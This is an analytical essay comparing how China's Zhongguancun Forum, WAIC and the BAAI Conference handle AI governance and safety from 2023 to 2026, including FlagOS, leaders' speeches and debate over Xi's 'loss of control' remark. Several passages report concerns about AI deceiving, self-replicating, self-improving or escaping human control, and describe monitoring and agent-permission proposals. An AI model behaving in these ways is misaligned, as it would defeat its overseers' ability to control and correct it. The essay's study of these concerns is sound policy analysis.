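Lin Xin, a vice-minister of science and technology, had listed four features of the edition at a press conference: cooperation between Beijing and its neighbours, the integration of technology with industry, the training of talent, and openness. Jin Wei, the vice-mayor, added the wide application of AI, but neither official presented governance as a feature. Both remarks are in China Daily's collected coverage of the forum, which opens with Zhang Chenxu (2026), *China, ASEAN eye deeper innovation cooperation*.

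AI Theme Day, on 27 March, was mostly about open source. Its organisers launched the Zhongguancun Artificial Intelligence Open Source Alliance and the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Association and announced FlagOS 2.0, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026). Haidian also promoted a nine-kilometre "AI innovation belt" along an old railway line to attract foreign investors, according to Beijing Municipal Government's preview of the event, *AI Day to open Friday at Zhongguancun Forum with global scientists, entrepreneurs* (2026).

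FlagOS is free software that lets the same AI model run on chips from different makers. BAAI and 22 other institutions developed version 2.0. A model performs many basic calculations, called operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Chip makers normally supply their own code for these, so a model that runs well on one chip may need a lot of rewriting for another. In CCTV's *AI open-source system FlagOS 2.0 released at ZGC Forum* (2026), Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, described this fragmentation as a major challenge and said the solution was a shared layer between the models and the chips.

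That layer has four main parts, according to the project's own documentation, FlagOS:

- FlagGems is a library of operators, written in a programming language that several kinds of chip can support.
- FlagTree is a compiler, which translates that code into instructions for each chip.
- FlagCX moves data between chips, including chips of different makes.
- FlagScale organises the training and running of large models across many chips at once.

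Plug-ins connect these parts to tools that developers already use, and another program moves existing models to Chinese chips and tests them there. A shared layer is worth having only if models run on it almost as fast as on the chip makers' own software, but CCTV's report includes no speed figures.

FlagOS version 1.5 was already available by October 2025, and the city's development and reform commission had supported it. The 2023 measures had promised work on software for domestic chips, so FlagOS is one of the better examples of a forum policy that led to something people can use. The need for such software grew when the United States added BAAI to its export restriction list in March 2025, the month of that year's forum. A year later, BAAI signed a cooperation agreement at the forum with the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit open-source software body with its legal seat in the European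 Union.

The day before AI Theme Day, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented its work on RISC-V, an open-source processor design (Xinhua, *China unveils major RISC-V achievements, opens new path for open-source chip industry*, 2026). A white paper on "sovereign AI", meaning a country's control over its own AI, was also due for release at the open-source session (白, *论坛抢先看丨智能经济打开发展新空间,看AI如何重构产业价值与创新生态*, 2026). A country under export controls can use open software to gain this control, because no foreign supplier can withdraw it.

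Yang Zhilin, founder of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, made the commercial case for open models in an interview at the forum. He expected open and closed models to become similarly capable. Open models could then win, he said, because more people would build on them. He said the scarce resource at that point would be the energy and computing power needed to run models on a huge scale.

Open models also raise a governance problem that neither Yang nor Lin addressed in their published remarks. Under the Ethical Norms that Xue Lan presented at the 2021 forum, people may halt an AI system at any time, but a company cannot shut down copies of its model that others have downloaded.

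The investors had their own session on 29 March. Zhu Jun showed how Shengshu was using a "world model", which predicts how a physical scene will change, to help robots play chess and fold clothes. He said the shortage of good data was still holding the field back, according to *AI创新加速落地 硬核成果重构产业生态* (郑 and 杨, 2026). His company trains first on plentiful unlabelled data, then adds a small amount of high-quality labelled data.

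BIGAI held its General Artificial Intelligence Forum the same day. The programme included a school education platform, an engine for robots called Tongzhi Brain, and the third version of Tong Tong. BIGAI promoted this version as the "world's first" general intelligent agent, much as it had the second version a year earlier. The city government repeated BIGAI's claim in its notice without naming any test or rival system.

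After the session, BIGAI's executive vice-president, Dong Le, gave China Daily a video interview on global AI governance. The headline of the accompanying item in *Expert* (Dong Senhe, 2026) described China's solutions as ones that "prioritize inclusiveness". Ding had also used "inclusive" in his speech. In Chinese diplomacy the word usually refers to developing countries' access to technology and their say in the rules, which is a separate governance question from whether developers can control their systems.

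Ethics had a panel in 2026, at an AI Young Scientists Forum hosted by Renmin University of China. Ammar Younas' *Moderation and Contributions at Zhongguancun Forum AI Young Scientists Forum 2026* (2026) is the moderator's account of the panel. The speakers discussed ethics, governance frameworks, culture and international cooperation, and the participants launched a youth initiative for "AI with warmth". As in 2025, the organisers placed the subject in an event for young people. The preview by 白 describes six other AI events, on health care, open source, video technology, display screens, a short-video contest and general AI. None was about safety, although the health session was to include a speaker from an international body for responsible AI in medicine.

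### How the balance moved

*New report on the state of AI safety in China* singled out the 2023 forum for its in-depth discussion of AI risks, and the coverage of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 forums describes nothing comparable. The AI programme moved towards industry, with new models in 2024, robots and applications in 2025, and shared software and investment in 2026. Governance was added to the vice-premier's speech in 2026, in general terms, while the known discussions of AI ethics were at the edge of the programme. A serious session could still have gone unreported among the dozens of parallel forums.

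Interest in AI safety continued in Beijing, however. On 1 March 2026, another conference in the city held a session on AI security and governance, covering risk prevention and industry standards, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). In July, Xi said in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

The closest comparison is the China Development Forum, run by a research centre under the State Council. It held a session on AI governance in Beijing on 23 March, two days before the ZGC Forum opened. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, told the session that people must firmly prevent AI from developing the ability to escape human control. Xue Lan was on the same panel.

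## How the forum compares with the World AI Conference and the BAAI Conference

Two other annual conferences, the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai and the BAAI Conference in Beijing, cover AI in more depth than the ZGC Forum. WAIC, which Shanghai has hosted since 2018, is more like the forum because national leaders open both.

| Year | Opening speaker at the ZGC Forum, and AI risk | Opening speaker at WAIC, and AI risk |
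|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang; China Daily reported nothing on AI risk | Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary; promised "healthy development" of AI |
| 2024 | Ding; AI is a field for cooperation in Beijing Daily's readout, which mentions no AI risks | Premier Li Qiang; challenges in law, security, employment and ethics |
| 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing; no mention of AI in Xinhua's report | Li; hallucinations, deepfakes and AI proliferation |
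| 2026 | Ding; social risks and ethical challenges from technology in general, in Beijing Daily's readout | President Xi Jinping; early warning, emergency response and "loss of control" |

In 2023 the ZGC Forum had the more senior speaker, since Ding sat on the Party's Standing Committee and Chen, who spoke at WAIC, did not. Chen's remarks are in China Services Info's *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (2023). In 2024 WAIC had the more senior guest when Li, China's second-ranked official, went to Shanghai. Nobody of his rank had attended WAIC before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's conference.

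The comparison is a little unfair to the ZGC Forum, which covers all of science. A premier opening an AI conference has to talk about AI, but a vice-premier speaking in Zhongguancun also has fields such as quantum computing and gene therapy to cover. Ding has discussed AI risk at another general event, the World Economic Forum, where he warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He also called for robust rules to stop AI becoming a "Pandora's Box". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, includes both remarks. Ding's silence on AI risk in Beijing therefore probably reflects the occasion more than his opinions.

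### The leaders and documents at WAIC

WAIC also has the backing of central government bodies and a city. According to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), Shanghai officials introduced it in 2018 as an event that the State Council and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, among others, had approved and co-hosted. Since 2024 the organisers have paired it with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which encourages foreign governments to attend and Chinese leaders to present documents.

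In his 2024 speech, Li said AI posed challenges in law, security, employment, ethics and morality, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). Xi had listed almost the same challenges in a 2018 letter to WAIC, as Thome reports. The change in 2024 was the rank of the person who delivered the message at the conference.

The conference also adopted the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which Chen announced. It calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, according to TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024). It also calls for companies to obey the laws of the countries where they provide AI, which they are already required to do.

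The more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 made 13 proposals, including risk testing, platforms for safety tests that several countries would recognise, a framework for sharing information about threats, and more research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs). Concordia AI welcomed these provisions but noted two weaknesses: the plan came out under WAIC's name instead of directly from the central government, and no public body was responsible for carrying it out.

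Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that year, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Officials gave few details at first. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The World AI Cooperation Organization is based in Shanghai, and no major Western democracy is among its founders. Its creation is good evidence that a WAIC announcement can lead to an institution, but it tells us little about safety because the early agenda is training and access to computing and data for developing countries.

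Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in 2026. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). In his keynote of 17 July, which state media published in full, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that also appears in the English translation of the 2021 Ethical Norms. His statement near the end that China and others must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" was new (Xi, *Full text*, 2026).

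The official readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), omits those words but keeps most of the passage on risk. If China had released only the readout, as it usually does for speeches at the ZGC Forum, outsiders would have missed the phrase that specialists later argued about most.

On the day of Xi's speech, officials at WAIC also released an action plan on international AI ethics governance. It asks countries to address ethics throughout an AI system's life and to sort risks into categories and tiers, "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). A country could meet those terms by doing very little. MOST had published the 2021 Norms, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) guided the 2026 plan, four months after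 leading the adoption of trial rules on AI ethics review. Within five years, the main official releases on AI ethics had moved from MOST to MIIT and from Beijing to Shanghai.

### What Xi meant by loss of control

MIRI took the phrase as a warning that AI could escape human control. This is a natural reading, but the memo, which collects statements to show that China wants to coordinate, does not consider other readings. The Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), does not specify who loses control of what, so it could also refer to a company losing control of a product or a government losing control of an industry.

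Several specialists discussed the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, thought the phrase probably referred to AI systems misbehaving, and she knew of no earlier case of Xi applying it specifically to AI. She was less sure that China's leaders worried about alignment. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay with a much broader idea of control, which included preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

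Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". She said Chinese officials gave the safety of the underlying models low priority while those models lagged behind American ones, and took more interest in it as the models caught up. She pointed to Xi's mention of early warning, which was not new in 2026, and to his distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks. Arcesati agreed that the distinction might indicate concern about flaws in how developers design models. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

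Two contributors to the same publication gave the most sharply contrasting accounts. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, who had also travelled to Shanghai, reported that his contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information. He found loss of control "largely absent from lab priorities", and several developers told him that existing rules were already a burden.

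Triolo and Graylin can both be right, because Triolo was judging a speech and a growing group of research institutes, while Graylin was mainly judging companies and regulators. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI and biology. This weakens Graylin's point about regulators and makes Arcesati's first reading, that Xi had misbehaving AI systems in mind, more likely. It does not show that developers have changed how they train or test their systems.

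### Safety research at WAIC

WAIC includes events dedicated to technical safety. On 5 July 2024, Concordia AI held a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum there with sessions on research, testing, policy guidance and international cooperation. A Shanghai official opened the forum and promised support for testing large models and for safety researchers, according to Concordia AI (2024).

In the discussion, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained that existing safety methods break easily under deliberate attack, and described newer ones that steer a model by changing its internal activity. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy or improve themselves. The researchers on their panel agreed that current alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, wanted 10% of AI research and development spending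 to go to safety, while the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported one-third.

Zeng Yi had presented only the diplomatic half of his argument at the ZGC Forum in Beijing that April, when he called for a UN body. Here he called for a central UN office for AI, and also spoke about red lines and the difficulty of controlling systems that evolve by themselves.

Safety became a top item on the WAIC programme in 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, ran a three-hour plenary on development and safety. Yu Xiaohui, head of a state-affiliated institute that helps write technical standards, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the same conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework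 for managing severe risks, with warning indicators and red lines for dangers such as deception and self-replication. A companion report gives the results of testing 18 large models against those indicators and red lines.

These sessions were still a small part of the whole. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance among the more than 100 held in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. Concordia AI has a stake in the subject, since it runs one of the forums and helped write the framework, but others reported much the same. In 2026, Sixth Tone found governance and safety prominent throughout WAIC, and Samm Sacks, writing for DigiChina, described small sessions on whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should have lifelong identity numbers.

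Concordia AI's own forum that year added agents to its title. Its speakers included Xue Lan and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and leading voice on AI risk. They discussed openly released models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. On 19 July, Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring risks in leading models. Concordia AI reported that by August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Coverage of the ZGC Forum mentions no similar measurement.

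### The BAAI Conference

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed FlagOS with its partners, runs the BAAI Conference. MOST and the Beijing government, two of the ZGC Forum's hosts, backed the academy's founding in 2018, and Beijing's mayor opened the 2025 conference. But the audience is mostly researchers, and the programme looks more like an academic meeting than a trade fair or a summit.

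Because of that audience, the BAAI Conference took up AI safety early. In June 2023, two weeks after the ZGC Forum, it held a session on AI safety and alignment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke there by video and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to the field. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, also gave a talk by video. Concordia AI's study of that year singled out the BAAI Conference and the ZGC Forum, but not WAIC.

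In March 2024 the academy helped host a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series in which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. At the 2025 BAAI Conference, Bengio spoke about the catastrophic risks of AI agents that nobody can control. The BAAI Conference has been a better source than the ZGC Forum for technical arguments about safety. It is a poor source for government policy, because a scientist's keynote does not commit the government to anything, even when a mayor has opened the event.

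### Two checks on the forum's weight

The first check is the Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025, held less than a month after that year's ZGC Forum closed. It was the Politburo's first on the subject since 2018. Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) rated this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. The readout includes no agency, threshold or deadline, but the published versions of Zhang Guoqing's March speech contain nothing similar to the measures Xi called for.

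Xi used almost the same words in his keynote at WAIC fifteen months later. They had originated in a closed Party meeting, so he was not just telling foreign guests what they wanted to hear. Zheng Nanning, the computer vision expert who lectured at the Politburo session, also later warned at WAIC that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". By contrast, the readout of Ding's speech at the March 2026 ZGC Forum contains nothing about monitoring or early warning.

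The second check is against the China Development Forum, which brings officials together with foreign executives and scholars. Its AI governance symposium took place two days before the 2026 ZGC Forum opened. Li Meng warned there about AI escaping human control, and Xue Lan spoke about agents, programs that carry out complex tasks by themselves. Xue cited an evaluation in which researchers found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular agent tool.

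Xue argued that regulators had concentrated on the content AI generates and now needed to look at the actions it takes. He proposed limiting each agent's permissions, monitoring it throughout a task and making sure people can intervene, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026). The economist Christopher Pissarides wanted high-risk applications to pass stress tests in a controlled setting before regulators allowed their release. These proposals were not government policy, but the panel produced more concrete ideas for governing AI in one afternoon than appear in the published accounts of that week's AI Theme Day.

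### The case for the ZGC Forum

This arguably gives too much credit to speeches. WAIC's declaration and action plans address the whole world but are not binding. Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI, which the city announced at the ZGC Forum, at least committed a government with a budget, and computing subsidies followed. MOST's 2021 Norms also came out at the forum, years before WAIC had a governance document of similar detail. Zhongguancun is still worth watching for companies looking for cheap computing.

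The objection holds for industrial policy and for the city of Beijing, but less well for national policy on AI risk, where the strongest example is from 2021. Concordia AI calls WAIC China's flagship AI event and Thome calls it a leading forum on AI, but neither ranks it against the ZGC Forum or the BAAI Conference. Placing WAIC first on AI governance is an inference from the seniority of its speakers, the documents released there and the time given to safety.

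Beijing's own safety specialists also seem to see WAIC as a place to take their work. Triolo describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing advanced models while institutes in Beijing, including Zeng's and one at Tsinghua, work out which risks to test for. He formed this view in Shanghai, where researchers from both Beijing institutes had come for WAIC.
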